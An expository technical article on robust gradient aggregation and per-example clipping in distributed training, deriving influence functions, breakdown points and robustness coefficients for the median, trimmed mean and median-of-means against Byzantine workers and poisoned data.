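# Robust gradient aggregation and per-example clipping as bounded-influence estimation

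## The averaging step in training and how its robustness is measured

Robust gradient aggregation is a set of methods for training machine-learning models when some of the data or computers may be faulty or hostile. Most modern models learn by gradient descent. At each step, a computer calculates a vector for each of many examples, describing how the model's parameters should change, and then averages these vectors. A single bad vector can move the average arbitrarily far. A robust aggregation rule replaces the average with an estimate that a few bad vectors can move only a limited distance. A related method, per-example clipping, shortens long vectors before averaging them. Both methods aim for what statisticians call bounded influence, a limit on how much any one data point can change an estimate. The tools for measuring it come from robust statistics, the study of estimators that still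 work when part of the data does not follow the assumed model.

### Training as repeated estimation of a mean

A model's d parameters form a vector θ. The loss ℓ(θ; z) measures how badly the model does on one training example z. The gradient ∇ℓ(θ; z) is a vector of d numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss changes as one parameter increases. Training is meant to reduce the population risk, which is the average loss over the whole data distribution. The gradient of that risk is the expectation E[∇ℓ(θ; z)], which nobody can compute exactly without access to the whole distribution.

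Stochastic gradient descent estimates it instead. The algorithm draws a batch of n examples, computes their gradients g_1, …, g_n, and updates the parameters by

θ ← θ − η · (g_1 + … + g_n)/n,

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step. It then draws a new batch, computes new gradients at the new θ, and repeats.

Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) observe in *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation* that the gradient of the population risk is "simply a multivariate mean vector", so any good method of estimating a mean is a candidate for the averaging step. Classical robust statistics alters the loss function, and minimising the altered loss is often a non-convex problem with no efficient solution. Robust gradient estimation keeps the original loss and uses a robust estimate of its gradient at each step.

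An aggregation rule A turns the n gradient vectors of one step into a single vector. The simplest rule is the plain average. Of the n vectors, f are bad, and ε = f/n is the contamination fraction. The standard deviation of one coordinate across the good vectors is σ. Clipping shortens any vector longer than c to length c.

### Where bad vectors come from

Some bad gradients come from bad examples, such as a mislabelled image, a corrupted record, or a text that someone planted on purpose. The training machine computes the gradients of these examples correctly, so a person who plants an example chooses its gradient only indirectly. How much control they have depends on the loss. In linear regression with squared loss, an example with input x and target y has gradient (⟨x, θ⟩ − y)·x, so someone who knows θ at that step can produce any vector v by setting x = v and y = ⟨v, θ⟩ − 1. In logistic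 regression, the factor in front of x always lies between −1 and 1, so the gradient can never be longer than x.

Bad vectors can also come from the machines that compute the gradients. In distributed training, a central server sends the current parameters to n worker machines. Each computes a gradient on its own share of the data and sends it back, and the server combines the n gradients. Federated training works the same way, but the workers are clients, such as phones or hospitals, that keep their data private. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) sets out the standard model of failure. Up to f of the n workers are Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may behave in any way. They know the aggregation rule, see the honest workers' vectors before sending their own, and coordinate with one another. The server is reliable,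 and if a worker sends nothing, the server treats its vector as zero. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) lists software and hardware bugs, poisoned data and hostile participants as causes of Byzantine behaviour. The model covers all of these because it allows Byzantine workers to send any vector.

A Byzantine worker therefore has at least as much freedom as a bad example, and usually more. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (2025) concludes that Byzantine failures hurt generalization, meaning performance on new data, more than data poisoning does. The gap may be narrower than it looks. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) cites work suggesting that gradient attacks and data poisoning are equivalent in important respects, and evidence that poisoning can succeed against large language models with a near-constant number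 of samples.

Robustness also depends on which vectors the aggregation rule receives. The contamination fraction ε always refers to these vectors, which may be per-example gradients or whole workers' averages. Suppose 100 workers each average the gradients of 1,000 examples, and 100 of the 100,000 examples are bad. If one worker holds all the bad examples, only one of the 100 averages is bad, and a robust rule on the server can handle it. If each worker holds one bad example, every average is slightly wrong, so no rule on the server can find a clean majority.

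The plain average fails completely against a single Byzantine worker. Suppose the worker wants the server to compute some vector U. Having seen the other n − 1 vectors, it sends

g_n = n·U − (g_1 + … + g_{n−1}),

and the average is exactly U. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every linear combination with non-zero weights, so reweighting the workers does not help unless the server already knows which weight to set to zero.

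For aggregation rules other than averaging, robustness depends on which of three quantities is measured: how far a single vector can move the aggregate, how far a fraction ε of the vectors can move it in one step, or how far that fraction can move the trained parameters over many steps. A rule can do well on one measure and badly on another, and much confusion comes from treating a guarantee about one as if it covered the others.

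### What one vector can do

The statistical model of bad data is older than distributed training. Peter Huber proposed it in 1964. Let F be the distribution of good observations and Q any other distribution. The contaminated distribution is

F_ε = (1 − ε)F + εQ.

Each observation comes from F with probability 1 − ε and from Q with probability ε. When Q puts all its mass at one point z, the mixture is (1 − ε)F + εδ_z, where δ_z is the distribution that always returns z. This contamination is milder than a Byzantine attack. The number of bad observations is random and Q does not depend on the good observations in the sample, whereas f Byzantine workers can choose their vectors after seeing the honest ones.

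To measure the effect of contamination, one treats an estimator as a function T of the whole distribution. The mean is T(F) = E_F[x], and applying the same T to the observed sample gives the sample average. The influence function, which Frank Hampel developed in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), is the derivative of T as a little mass moves to the point z:

IF(z; T, F) = lim_{ε→0} [T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) − T(F)] / ε.

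The factor 1 − ε keeps the total probability equal to one. *Visually Communicating and Teaching Intuition for Influence Functions* (Fisher and Kennedy, 2019) explains that extra mass at one point has to come out of the rest of the distribution.

For the mean μ the calculation takes two lines. Expectation is linear, so

T((1 − ε)F + εδ_z) = (1 − ε)μ + εz = μ + ε(z − μ).

Moving a fraction ε of the distribution's mass to a point z changes the mean from μ to (1 − ε)μ + εz. The change divided by ε is z − μ, which is the influence function of the mean. No limit is needed because the ratio is the same for every ε. The formula also holds for vectors, so a bad gradient z moves the average directly towards itself, in proportion to its distance from the mean, and that distance has no upper bound.

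With a finite sample the corresponding quantity is the sensitivity curve. Take n observations, add one more at z, and rescale the change:

SC(z) = (n + 1) · [T(x_1, …, x_n, z) − T(x_1, …, x_n)].

In a small example, five honest workers send the numbers 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, whose mean and median are both 1.0. If a sixth worker sends 100, the mean becomes 105/6 = 17.5, while the median becomes 1.05, the midpoint of 1.0 and 1.1. The sensitivity curve of the mean at z = 100 is 6 × (17.5 − 1.0) = 99, which is z minus the old mean, as the influence function predicts. For the median it is 6 × (1.05 − 1.0) = 0.3. If the sixth worker sends a million instead, the mean rises to about 166,668, but the median stays at 1.05, as it does for any sixth value of 1.1 or more.

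The gross-error sensitivity is the largest size that the influence function reaches at any point:

γ(T, F) = sup_z ‖IF(z; T, F)‖.

An estimator with finite γ has bounded influence, which statisticians also call B-robustness. The mean has γ = ∞ when observations can lie anywhere. Per-example clipping uses the fact that the mean's influence never exceeds a in size if observations can only lie between 0 and a.

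The gross-error sensitivity γ gives a quick estimate of the damage from a small fraction of bad data. Nagy (2025), in *Robust Statistical Methods*, uses the derivative to show that, for small ε, contamination can shift the estimate by at most about ε·γ. With γ = 2 and 1% of the vectors bad, the estimate moves by at most roughly 0.02. This is a linear approximation around ε = 0, and Nagy warns that some estimators are robust by gross-error sensitivity but not by maximum bias, or the reverse. As a partial remedy, *Convergence Rates for Differentially Private Statistical Estimation* (Chaudhuri and Hsu, 2012) defines both the influence function and the gross-error sensitivity at a fixed contamination size ρ instead of taking the limit, so ρ can be 1/n, the weight of one observation.

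### What a fraction of the vectors can do in one step

Once more than a trace of the data is bad, the natural quantity is the maximum bias,

b(ε) = sup_Q ‖T((1 − ε)F + εQ) − T(F)‖,

the furthest that an ε share of arbitrary data can push the estimate. The breakdown point is the smallest ε at which b(ε) becomes infinite. For the mean, the contaminated value is (1 − ε)μ + ε·m, where m is the mean of Q. Whatever ε is, so long as it is not zero, m can be as large as one likes. So b(ε) = ∞ for every ε > 0, and the breakdown point of the mean is 0. In a batch of a million examples, one is enough.

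The opposite extreme is a breakdown point of 1/2. If half the vectors are at one point and half are at another point far away, the rule cannot determine from the data which half is honest. *A theoretical framework for M-posteriors* (2025) gives the general result that no translation-equivariant estimator of location, meaning one that shifts by a when every observation shifts by a, has a breakdown point above 1/2.

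The breakdown point is a crude measure because an estimate can be useless long before it is infinite. *The Threshold Breakdown Point* (Ke and Avella Medina, 2026) covers the range between a single bad point with infinitesimal weight and complete breakdown. Its threshold breakdown point is the smallest share of a given sample that must be replaced to move the estimate by a chosen amount. As that amount goes to infinity, this becomes the ordinary breakdown point. Its inverse, the m-sensitivity, is the largest shift that replacing m observations can cause.

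The earlier calculation added a sixth value to the five honest ones, but bad values can also replace honest ones. Replacing one of the five can move the median by up to 0.1. For example, changing 0.8 to 100 makes 1.1 the middle value. Replacing two can move the median by up to 0.2, and replacing three gives the bad values a majority, so they can move it by any amount. If an error of 0.1 is tolerable but 0.15 is not, the median's threshold breakdown point for this sample is 2/5, while its ordinary breakdown point is 3/5. Replacing a single value can move the mean by any amount, so both of its breakdown points are 1/5.

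Bad vectors can also do harm without shifting the average. Nagy considers good data with variance 1 and contamination with the same centre but three times the standard deviation. If a fraction ε of the data is contaminated, the variance of a single observation is 1 + 8ε, so with a tenth contaminated the mean needs 1.8 times as many observations to be as accurate as it would be on clean data. If the contaminating distribution has infinite variance, so does the mixture, however small ε is, which is why heavy-tailed gradients cause trouble even without an attacker.

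### The robustness coefficient

Influence functions and breakdown points describe an estimator at a distribution. The literature on Byzantine workers mostly uses a different measure, defined only on the n vectors that the server holds. It measures the error between the rule's output and the average of the honest vectors, relative to how much the honest vectors differ from one another.

Allouah and colleagues call a rule (f, κ)-robust if, for any n vectors and any subset S of n − f of them,

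‖A(g_1, …, g_n) − ḡ_S‖² ≤ κ · (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖g_i − ḡ_S‖²,

where ḡ_S is the average of the vectors in S. The left side is the squared bias and the sum on the right is the variance of the honest vectors. The inequality must hold for every S because the server does not know which vectors are honest.

The weakness of this definition is that κ is not unique. If a rule satisfies the inequality with κ = 4, it also satisfies it with κ = 6, so the published κ of a rule may reflect the rule or only the proof. Bareilles and colleagues removed the ambiguity by taking the smallest value that works:

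κ*(A) = sup ‖A(g_1, …, g_n) − ḡ_S‖² / [(1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} ‖g_i − ḡ_S‖²],

with the supremum over all sets of n vectors and all subsets S of size n − f. A rule is (f, κ)-robust exactly when κ ≥ κ*, so the older guarantees all survive as upper bounds on the robustness coefficient κ*. Several that earlier work had considered tight turn out to be loose. Two rules with proven values of 6 and 4 cannot be ranked on those numbers alone; two rules with known κ* can.

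The six numbers from before illustrate the definition with n = 6 and f = 1. If S contains the five honest values, their variance is 0.02. The median differs from their average by 0.05, so its ratio is 0.0025/0.02 = 0.125. The mean differs by 16.5 and its ratio is about 13,600. Because the sixth value could be arbitrarily large, κ* of the mean is infinite. The supremum also covers the case where 100 is honest and 0.8 is the bad value. The average of S is then 20.84 while the median is still 1.05, which raises the median's ratio to very nearly 0.25.

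Bareilles and colleagues state that κ* ≥ f/(n − 2f) for every aggregation rule, and for n = 6 and f = 1 this lower bound equals the 0.25 above. To see why the bound holds, suppose n − f vectors are at 0 and f vectors are at a unit vector e. If the honest set is the n − f zeros, its variance is zero, so a rule with finite κ* must output 0. If the honest set is instead the f copies of e and n − 2f of the zeros, the data are the same, so the output is still 0. The honest average is now e·f/(n − f), so the squared error is f²/(n − f)². The honest variance is f(n − 2f)/(n − f)², and the ratio of the squared error to the variance is f/(n − 2f).

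In terms of the contamination fraction ε, the bound is ε/(1 − 2ε). It equals 0.125 at ε = 0.1, 1/3 at ε = 0.2 and 2 at ε = 0.4, and it grows without limit as ε approaches 1/2. No rule that uses only the n vectors the server receives can get below it.

Even a small κ* can permit a large error when the model is large, because the honest variance in the denominator sums over all coordinates and is roughly d·σ². With a million parameters and κ* = 1/3, the guarantee permits an error of about 577σ.

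*Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) calls the criterion (b, κ)-robustness, where b is the number of bad workers. A second common standard is (δ, c)-robust aggregation, where δ is the contamination fraction and c is a constant unrelated to the clipping threshold. It measures disagreement by the average squared distance between pairs of honest vectors, and requires a squared error of at most cδ times a bound on that average. *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning* (2025) shows that a rule satisfying the first criterion with constant κ also satisfies the second with cδ = (κ/2)(1 − 1/(n − f)). For ten workers, two of them bad, and κ = 1/3, cδ is about 0.146 and c is about 0.73.

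### What happens over many steps

The discussion so far covers one training step, but the person training the model cares about the final parameters. An error in the aggregate matters only to the extent that it changes them.

Allouah and colleagues provide the link for workers that compute exact gradients on all their local data at every step. Let L bound how fast the honest gradients change as θ moves, and let G² bound the variance between the honest workers' gradients, which is not zero when they hold different data. After T steps with learning rate 1/L, the method returns parameters at which the squared length of the average honest gradient is at most

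4κG² + 4L·(initial loss − lowest possible loss)/T.

Only the second term shrinks as training goes on. If every honest worker holds the same data, then G = 0, all honest vectors are identical at every step, and the bad workers cannot stop training from reaching a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, for any finite κ.

Real training uses random batches, so honest vectors differ at every step even when the workers draw from identical data, and bad workers can hide within those differences. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, showed that a rule can limit the attackers' influence in every round and still fail over many rounds, because the attackers can push in the same direction each time. Their result covers every method whose output does not depend on which worker sent which vector, including every rule that uses only the current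 step's vectors. For any such method, there is a problem with a well-behaved convex loss on which the expected loss stays above the minimum by at least a constant times εσ²/μ, however long training runs. Here μ is the curvature of the loss and σ² bounds the total variance of an honest gradient. The result requires the number of bad workers to be large enough relative to the logarithm of the number of steps.

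A one-parameter loss shows where such a formula comes from. Let the loss be μθ²/2, so that the true gradient is μθ and the optimum is 0. If the aggregate is off by a constant b at every step, the update is θ ← θ − η(μθ + b), and θ stops changing at −b/μ, where the loss is b²/(2μ). A bias of size √ε·σ, which is small next to the noise in an individual gradient, gives a loss of εσ²/(2μ), the same form as the lower bound.

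If b = 0.05, the amount by which one bad worker moved the median, the parameter settles 0.5 units from the optimum when the curvature is 0.1 and 50 units away when it is 0.001. The excess loss grows from 0.0125 to 1.25. If the loss has no curvature, the parameter keeps drifting by ηb every step.

Karimireddy and colleagues point out that keeping a record of what each worker has sent avoids their lower bound only if the bad workers stay the same from round to round. If a different set can turn bad each time, the bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. Randomly drawn examples are closer to the second case than registered workers are, since the bad examples turn up in different places in different batches.

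Unlike a small persistent error, a single large error fades when the loss is quadratic. If one bad step moves the parameter away from the minimum, each later honest step multiplies the distance by 1 − ημ. Prasad and colleagues proved more generally that, under suitable conditions, gradient descent on a convex risk tolerates inaccurate gradients quite well. This is less reassuring for neural networks, whose losses are non-convex. A large enough jump can move the parameters into a region from which gradient descent leads to a different solution, and later honest steps may never bring them back.

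## Combining gradients one coordinate at a time: median, trimmed mean and median-of-means

The simplest robust aggregation rules handle each of the d parameters separately. For parameter j, the server takes the n numbers the workers sent, estimates their centre with a robust one-dimensional method, and writes the result into position j of the aggregate. These one-dimensional methods are old and well understood, so most of their properties follow from short calculations. However, small errors in the d coordinates can add up to a large error in the whole vector.

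### The three rules and their cost

The coordinate-wise median sorts the n values of each coordinate and takes the middle one, or the average of the two middle ones when n is even.

In each coordinate, the β-trimmed mean sorts the workers' values, drops the βn smallest and the βn largest, and averages the rest. A worker's value can be dropped in one coordinate and kept in another. With β = 0 this is the plain average, and as β approaches 1/2 it becomes the median.

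Median-of-means splits the n vectors into k groups of equal size, averages each group, and takes the coordinate-wise median of the k averages.

Suppose the honest workers again send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2, and a sixth worker sends 100. The median is 1.05. Trimming one value from each end leaves 0.9 to 1.2, whose average is also 1.05. Median-of-means on the pairs (0.8, 0.9), (1.0, 1.1) and (1.2, 100) gives group averages of 0.85, 1.05 and 50.6, whose median is 1.05. With two groups of three, however, the median of the group averages is their midpoint, which is the plain mean of all six values, 17.5.

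A selection algorithm finds the median of n numbers in time proportional to n, so all three rules take on the order of nd operations, as averaging does. Sorting instead adds a factor of log n. The larger difference from averaging is in memory, because an average needs only a running sum, while a median needs all n values of a coordinate at once. Storing 100 vectors of a million four-byte numbers takes 400 megabytes, and with a billion parameters it takes 400 gigabytes. The server can use less memory by processing the parameters in blocks, since the rules treat each coordinate separately.

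Because these rules aggregate each coordinate separately, their output can lie outside the convex hull of the inputs. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) is (0, 0, 0), although the entries of every weighted average of these vectors sum to 1. The output also depends on the choice of axes, so rotating the parameter space, aggregating, and rotating back can give a different result. Wu and Shi (2026) acknowledge this limitation for trimming in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*.

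### How far one vector can move a coordinate

In this derivation f(x), with an argument, is the density of the honest values at x, while f alone is still the number of bad vectors. Let m be the median of the distribution F, and move a share ε of the mass to a point z above m. The new median m_ε has half the total mass below it, and all of that half comes from F, so

(1 − ε)·F(m_ε) = 1/2, which gives F(m_ε) ≈ 1/2 + ε/2 for small ε.

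Near m the function F rises at the rate f(m), so F(m_ε) ≈ 1/2 + f(m)·(m_ε − m). Equating the two expressions gives m_ε − m ≈ ε/(2f(m)). A point below m gives the same shift downwards. The influence function is therefore

IF(z; median, F) = sign(z − m)/(2f(m)).

The influence depends on which side of the median z falls, not on how far away it is. For a standard normal distribution, the density at the median is 0.399 and the influence is ±1.25, which lecture notes from the University of British Columbia derive as sign(z)·√(π/2). If the density f(m) of the honest values at their median is small, for instance because they form two separate clusters, one vector can move the median a long way.

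The same argument works for any quantile. If x_u is the point with a share u of the mass below it, its influence function is (u − 1[z ≤ x_u])/f(x_u), where the bracket equals 1 if z ≤ x_u and 0 otherwise. The β-trimmed mean is the average of the quantiles between β and 1 − β, so its influence function is the average of theirs. Suppose F is symmetric around 0, and let q be the quantile at 1 − β. Substituting u = F(x) cancels the density and leaves

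IF(z) = [∫ from −q to q of (F(x) − 1[z ≤ x]) dx]/(1 − 2β).

By symmetry, F(x) integrates to q. The bracket integrates to the length of the part of the interval above z, which is q − z when z lies inside the interval, 0 when z is above it and 2q when z is below it. The difference is z inside the interval and ±q outside:

IF(z; β-trimmed mean, F) = clamp(z, −q, q)/(1 − 2β).

For a standard normal, 10% trimming has q = 1.28 and a gross-error sensitivity of 1.28/0.8 = 1.60. With 20% trimming, q = 0.84 and the sensitivity is 0.84/0.6 = 1.40. As β approaches 1/2, the sensitivity falls toward the median's value of 1.25.

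The flat ends of this function mean that an extreme vector has the maximum influence however far away it is, even though the rule drops it. The rule drops a fixed number of values from each end, so when a bad value is among those dropped from the top, an honest high value that would otherwise have been dropped stays in the average. In the example, dropping 100 and 0.8 leaves an average of 1.05 instead of 1.0.

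### What robustness costs on clean data

Schroth, Vlaski and Zoubir (2024), in *Sensitivity Curve Maximization*, note that lowering the gross-error sensitivity generally lowers efficiency too. A rule that always outputs zero has zero sensitivity but is useless. Among the classical rules, the median has the lowest nonzero sensitivity.

Efficiency compares the variances of estimators, which for these estimators are approximately E[IF(z)²]/n when n is large. On standard normal data, the variance is about 1/n for the mean, 1.06/n for 10% trimming and 1.14/n for 20% trimming. For the median it is about 1.25²/n, or 1.57/n, so the median of 100 clean values is about as accurate as the mean of 64.

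The table gives these figures for n = 100 and normally distributed honest values with standard deviation σ. The last column shows the largest shift when ten of the 100 values are bad, ignoring sampling noise. Median-of-means uses ten groups of ten.

| Rule | Gross-error sensitivity | Efficiency | Bad vectors needed to break it | Largest shift with ten bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | unbounded | 100% | 1 | unbounded |
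| 10% trimmed mean | 1.60σ | 94% | 11 | 0.21σ |
| 20% trimmed mean | 1.40σ | 87% | 21 | 0.16σ |
| Median | 1.25σ | 64% | 50 | 0.14σ |
| Median-of-means | about 4σ | 72% | 5 | unbounded |

The β-trimmed mean has a breakdown point of β, and the median has a breakdown point of 1/2. If the trimmed mean drops ten values from each end, an attacker who controls eleven can make them all arbitrarily large, and one of them will stay in the average.

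The efficiency ranking holds only for exactly normal data. In the previous section's mixture, where a tenth of the data is contaminated, the median and the mean both have a variance of about 1.8/n, while the 10% trimmed mean does better, at about 1.3/n. *Robust Estimation*, a survey of the classical work, traces this example to John Tukey in 1960 and puts the mean's efficiency in it at about 70%. Light trimming is a sensible default even without an attacker. Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico (2025) report in *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* that a 1977 comparison on real datasets often ranked 10% trimming among the best estimators, though a later reanalysis gave this weaker support.

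### Median-of-means, from one group to n

Median-of-means with k groups is the mean when k = 1 and the median when k = n. Between these extremes, its breakdown point depends on the number of groups, because a single bad vector can make its group's average arbitrary. *Robust Mean Estimation with the Bayesian Median of Means* (2019) gives the breakdown point as at least k/(2n). With 100 vectors in ten groups, five bad vectors in five different groups can make half the averages arbitrary, and therefore also the midpoint of the fifth and sixth averages in sorted order. If the bad vectors share groups, the rule can withstand many more, up to 40 if they fill four groups.

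A server can assign vectors to groups at random after receiving them, which prevents an attacker from choosing the worst arrangement. That arrangement can still arise by chance. Five bad vectors have a 33% chance of landing in five different groups in a single draw, and because training repeats the draw at every step, the chance of this happening at least once in ten steps is 98%.

Grouping also raises the influence of a single vector. An average of n/k normal values has standard deviation σ√(k/n), so one bad group moves the median of k averages by about 1.25σ√(k/n)/k. Multiplying by n gives a sensitivity of 1.25σ√(n/k). With ten vectors per group, the sensitivity is 4.0σ, more than three times that of the median. For normal data, grouping gains little efficiency over the median, since its efficiency also settles near 64% as the number of groups grows.

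Grouping narrows the gap between the median and the mean when the honest values are skewed. For an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is 0.69, while the median of averages of ten draws is 0.97. *Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) shows that when the third moment is finite, a number of groups proportional to √n is small enough for the error to behave as it would with normal data. But with √n groups, the method tolerates only about √n/2 bad vectors, or 0.5% of them when n = 10,000.

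*Generalization Bounds in the Presence of Outliers* (2020) argues that median-of-means needs at least twice as many groups as bad vectors to withstand them. *Uniform mean estimation via generic chaining* (2025) uses ten groups per bad vector so that at least 90% of groups are clean. At ε = 0.1, this requires n groups of one vector each, so median-of-means is just the median.

### Bias of order ε and bias of order √ε

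Ten bad values among 100 shift the median most when the attacker puts them all far out on one side, say the high side. Then 50 of the 90 honest values lie below the median, which puts it at their 55.6% quantile. For a normal distribution, this is 0.14σ above the centre, compared with the linear estimate of 0.1 × 1.25σ = 0.125σ from the influence function. For smooth, symmetric distributions like this one, the bias is proportional to ε when ε is small.

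If we assume only that the variance is at most σ², no estimator can do as well, by the same two-point argument as the lower bound on κ*. Data with a share ε at h and the rest at 0 could be clean data that are all 0 plus an attack, or entirely clean data with mean εh and variance ε(1 − ε)h². If h is chosen so that this variance is σ², the true mean is 0 in the first case and σ√(ε/(1 − ε)) in the second, so every rule errs by at least half the difference in one of the two cases. At ε = 0.01 that is 0.05σ, four times the median's bias on normal data.

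The median does not reach the √ε rate either, because its distance from the mean can approach σ under this assumption even with no bad vectors. For the exponential distribution, the distance is 0.31σ. Lecture notes from the University of Washington therefore use the median for corrupted normal data and a truncated mean when only the variance is bounded.

The trimmed mean covers the cases in between. Let ν_p be the p-th root of E|x − μ|^p, so that ν_2 = σ. Oliveira and colleagues prove that, for every p ≥ 1, contamination adds an error of at most a constant times ν_p·ε^((p−1)/p) to the sampling noise. No estimator can improve on this bound except in the constant. The factor in ε is √ε when the variance is finite and ε^(3/4) when the fourth moment is finite, and its exponent approaches 1 as p grows. For ε = 0.01, the factor is 0.2 with only 1.5 moments, where the variance may be infinite, 0.1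 with two moments and 0.03 with four.

To reach this rate, the server must trim ⌊εn⌋ + ⌈log(4/α)⌉ values from each end, where 1 − α is the desired confidence. With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it trims 15 values from each end and averages the remaining 70. Unlike the median, this rule therefore needs an upper bound on ε in advance. The constants in such theorems are also large, so the theorems show how the error scales but don't predict its size. For clean data with finite variance, one version of the guarantee bounds the error by 41σ/√n at 95% confidence, compared with 1.96σ/√n for the mean of normal data.

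Wu and Shi give a lemma that needs no distribution at all. Write each honest value as x_i = θ + d_i + u_i, where θ is the target, d_i is a fixed offset of size at most D, and u_i is noise of size at most U. The offset allows for honest workers that hold different data. Let V bound the size of the average noise, let t ≥ f be the number of values trimmed from each end, and let h = n − f be the number of honest values. Then

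|trimmed mean − θ| ≤ (h/(n − 2t))·(D + V) + (3t/(n − 2t))·(D + U).

In the proof, a bad value above every honest value is among the top f ≤ t values, so it is trimmed. The same holds at the bottom. Every bad value that remains therefore lies within the range of the honest values, at most D + U from θ. The retained sum equals the sum over all honest values, minus the trimmed honest values, plus the remaining bad values. Trimming removes at most 2t honest values and leaves at most t bad ones, which gives the factor 3t.

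For n = 100, f = t = 10 and D = 0, the bound is 1.125V + 0.375U. With normal noise, V is about 0.1σ and U is about 2.7σ, so the bound is roughly 1.1σ, about five times the 0.21σ in the table. It is loose because it counts every removed or surviving value as if it were as large as the most extreme honest one.

### From one coordinate to d

If the attacker can shift each coordinate by bσ, it can shift all of them at once, and the aggregate moves by a vector of length

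√(d·b²σ²) = σ·b·√d.

The influence of a single vector grows in the same way. For normal data, each entry of the median's influence function is ±1.25σ, so the whole vector has length 1.25σ√d. Coordinate-wise rules therefore have bounded influence for any fixed model, but the bound grows with the number of parameters.

Sampling noise also grows as √d, since the average of n clean vectors typically misses the true mean by σ√(d/n). With ε = 0.1 and n = 100, the noise is 0.10σ√d and the median's worst bias is 0.14σ√d, or 100σ and 140σ for a million parameters. The two errors are therefore similar in size in a single step. Adding workers at the same ε reduces only the noise, so with 10,000 workers the bias is 14 times the noise. The noise also averages out over many steps, but the bias may not.

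The attacker can cause this shift with inconspicuous vectors. An honest vector typically lies σ√d from the mean, while a bad vector whose every coordinate is 0.2σ above the mean lies only a fifth as far away. Because 0.2σ is above the shifted median of 0.14σ, larger coordinates would not move the median any further.

At moderate distances the robust rules can be worse than the mean. A bad value at distance z from the center moves the mean at the rate z. It moves the median of normal data at the rate 1.25σ, which is larger when z < 1.25σ. The 10% trimmed mean amplifies every value inside its cut-offs by 1/0.8 = 1.25, and its influence exceeds the mean's up to z = 1.60σ. Bad vectors placed about one standard deviation out in each coordinate fall in this range.

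Anderson and Phillips (2025) tested that placement in *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*. By default they drew 500 points in 500 dimensions from a normal distribution with σ = 1, replaced 10% with a tight cluster at distance √500 from the true mean, and averaged the Euclidean error of each estimate over five runs. The plain mean had an error of 2.47, of which about 2.24 is bias, a tenth of the cluster's distance. The best modern methods, which use directions rather than single coordinates, had errors near 1.05, about the same as the mean of the clean points alone. The coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean did considerably worse than those methods even with many samples, and at high contamination they appeared worse than the plain mean. On clean data the median was slightly worse than the mean, as its efficiency predicts, and the trimmed mean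 lost accuracy at high β.

In Anderson and Phillips's experiments, median-of-means with ten groups nearly matched the best methods at 10% contamination, which is puzzling. If the 50 bad points were spread evenly, each group of 50 would hold about five, every group average would shift by a tenth of the cluster's distance, and the rule would do no better than the mean. The result makes sense if the bad points sat next to each other in the data and filled a single group, because the median of the ten averages would discard that group. Anderson and Phillips describe the step only as splitting the data into chunks. Unless they shuffled the points first, the good score probably comes more from the order of the data than from the rule.

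### Training with the median and the trimmed mean

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, worked out what these rules achieve over a whole training run. Each of n workers holds N examples drawn independently from one distribution. At every step the honest workers send the exact gradient of their local loss, and the server applies the coordinate-wise median or the β-trimmed mean. If the population loss is smooth and strongly convex, meaning that its curvature is at least some λ > 0 in every direction, the distance from the optimum shrinks by a constant factor per step until it reaches a floor of 2Δ/λ. Here Δ bounds the aggregation error at all parameter values. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the dimension, Δ is of order

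- ε/√N + 1/√(nN) + 1/N for the median,
- β/√N + 1/√(nN) for the trimmed mean, with β ≥ ε.

The three terms come from the one-dimensional calculations. A worker's average over N examples has standard deviation of order 1/√N, and a share ε of bad workers shifts the median by about ε times that, which gives the term ε/√N. The term 1/√(nN) is the ordinary noise from all nN examples. The term 1/N is the gap between the median and the mean of a worker's average when the examples are skewed. With n = 100 workers, ε = 0.1 and N = 10,000, the three terms are 0.001, 0.001 and 0.0001, so skewness hardly matters. With N = 10 they are about 0.03, 0.03 and 0.1, so the skewness term is the largest.

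The median needs gradients with bounded variance and bounded skewness. The trimmed mean needs sub-exponential gradients, which have lighter tails and finite moments of every order. For strongly convex losses, Yin and colleagues prove that no algorithm can achieve a better error rate than ε/√N + 1/√(nN). The trimmed mean therefore has the best possible rate in ε, n and N if β is a fixed multiple of ε, and the median does when N is at least of order n. For smooth non-convex losses, they prove only that the true gradient has length at most √2·Δ at some step.

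The dimension changes this picture. The theorem for the median requires

ε + √(d·log(1 + nN·L̂D)/(n(1 − ε))) + 0.47·S/√N < 1/2,

where S bounds the skewness, L̂ measures how fast the gradients change with the parameters and D is the diameter of the parameter space. The square root alone forces the number of honest workers above 4d times a logarithm, which rules out neural networks. The bound for the trimmed mean has no such condition, but it is proportional to d.

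*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) also makes this point. If the gradient noise is normal with variance 1 in every direction, the guarantees of Yin and colleagues become ε√d/√N + d/√(nN), which is √d times the lower bound of ε/√N + √(d/(nN)). The extra √d in the ε term reflects a real weakness of coordinate-wise rules. When only the variance in each direction is bounded, by σ², their worst-case error for a single mean estimate is at least of order σ√(εd), while the best possible bias has no factor of √d. Large errors can occur even without an attacker. Suppose each coordinate of an honest vector independently equals 4.6σ with probability 0.05 and 0 otherwise, so that it has variance σ² and mean 0.23σ. With 100 workers, 10% trimming almost always removes every non-zero value in a coordinate and returns 0, so the aggregate's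 error is about 0.23σ√d. The extra √d in the noise term probably comes more from the proof, which has to cover all parameter values at once, than from the rules themselves. At any fixed parameter value, the median's noise on normal data is only 1.25 times the mean's.

Yin and colleagues ran their experiments on MNIST, splitting its 60,000 training images of handwritten digits evenly among the workers. Byzantine workers replaced each label y with 9 − y and then computed their gradients correctly.

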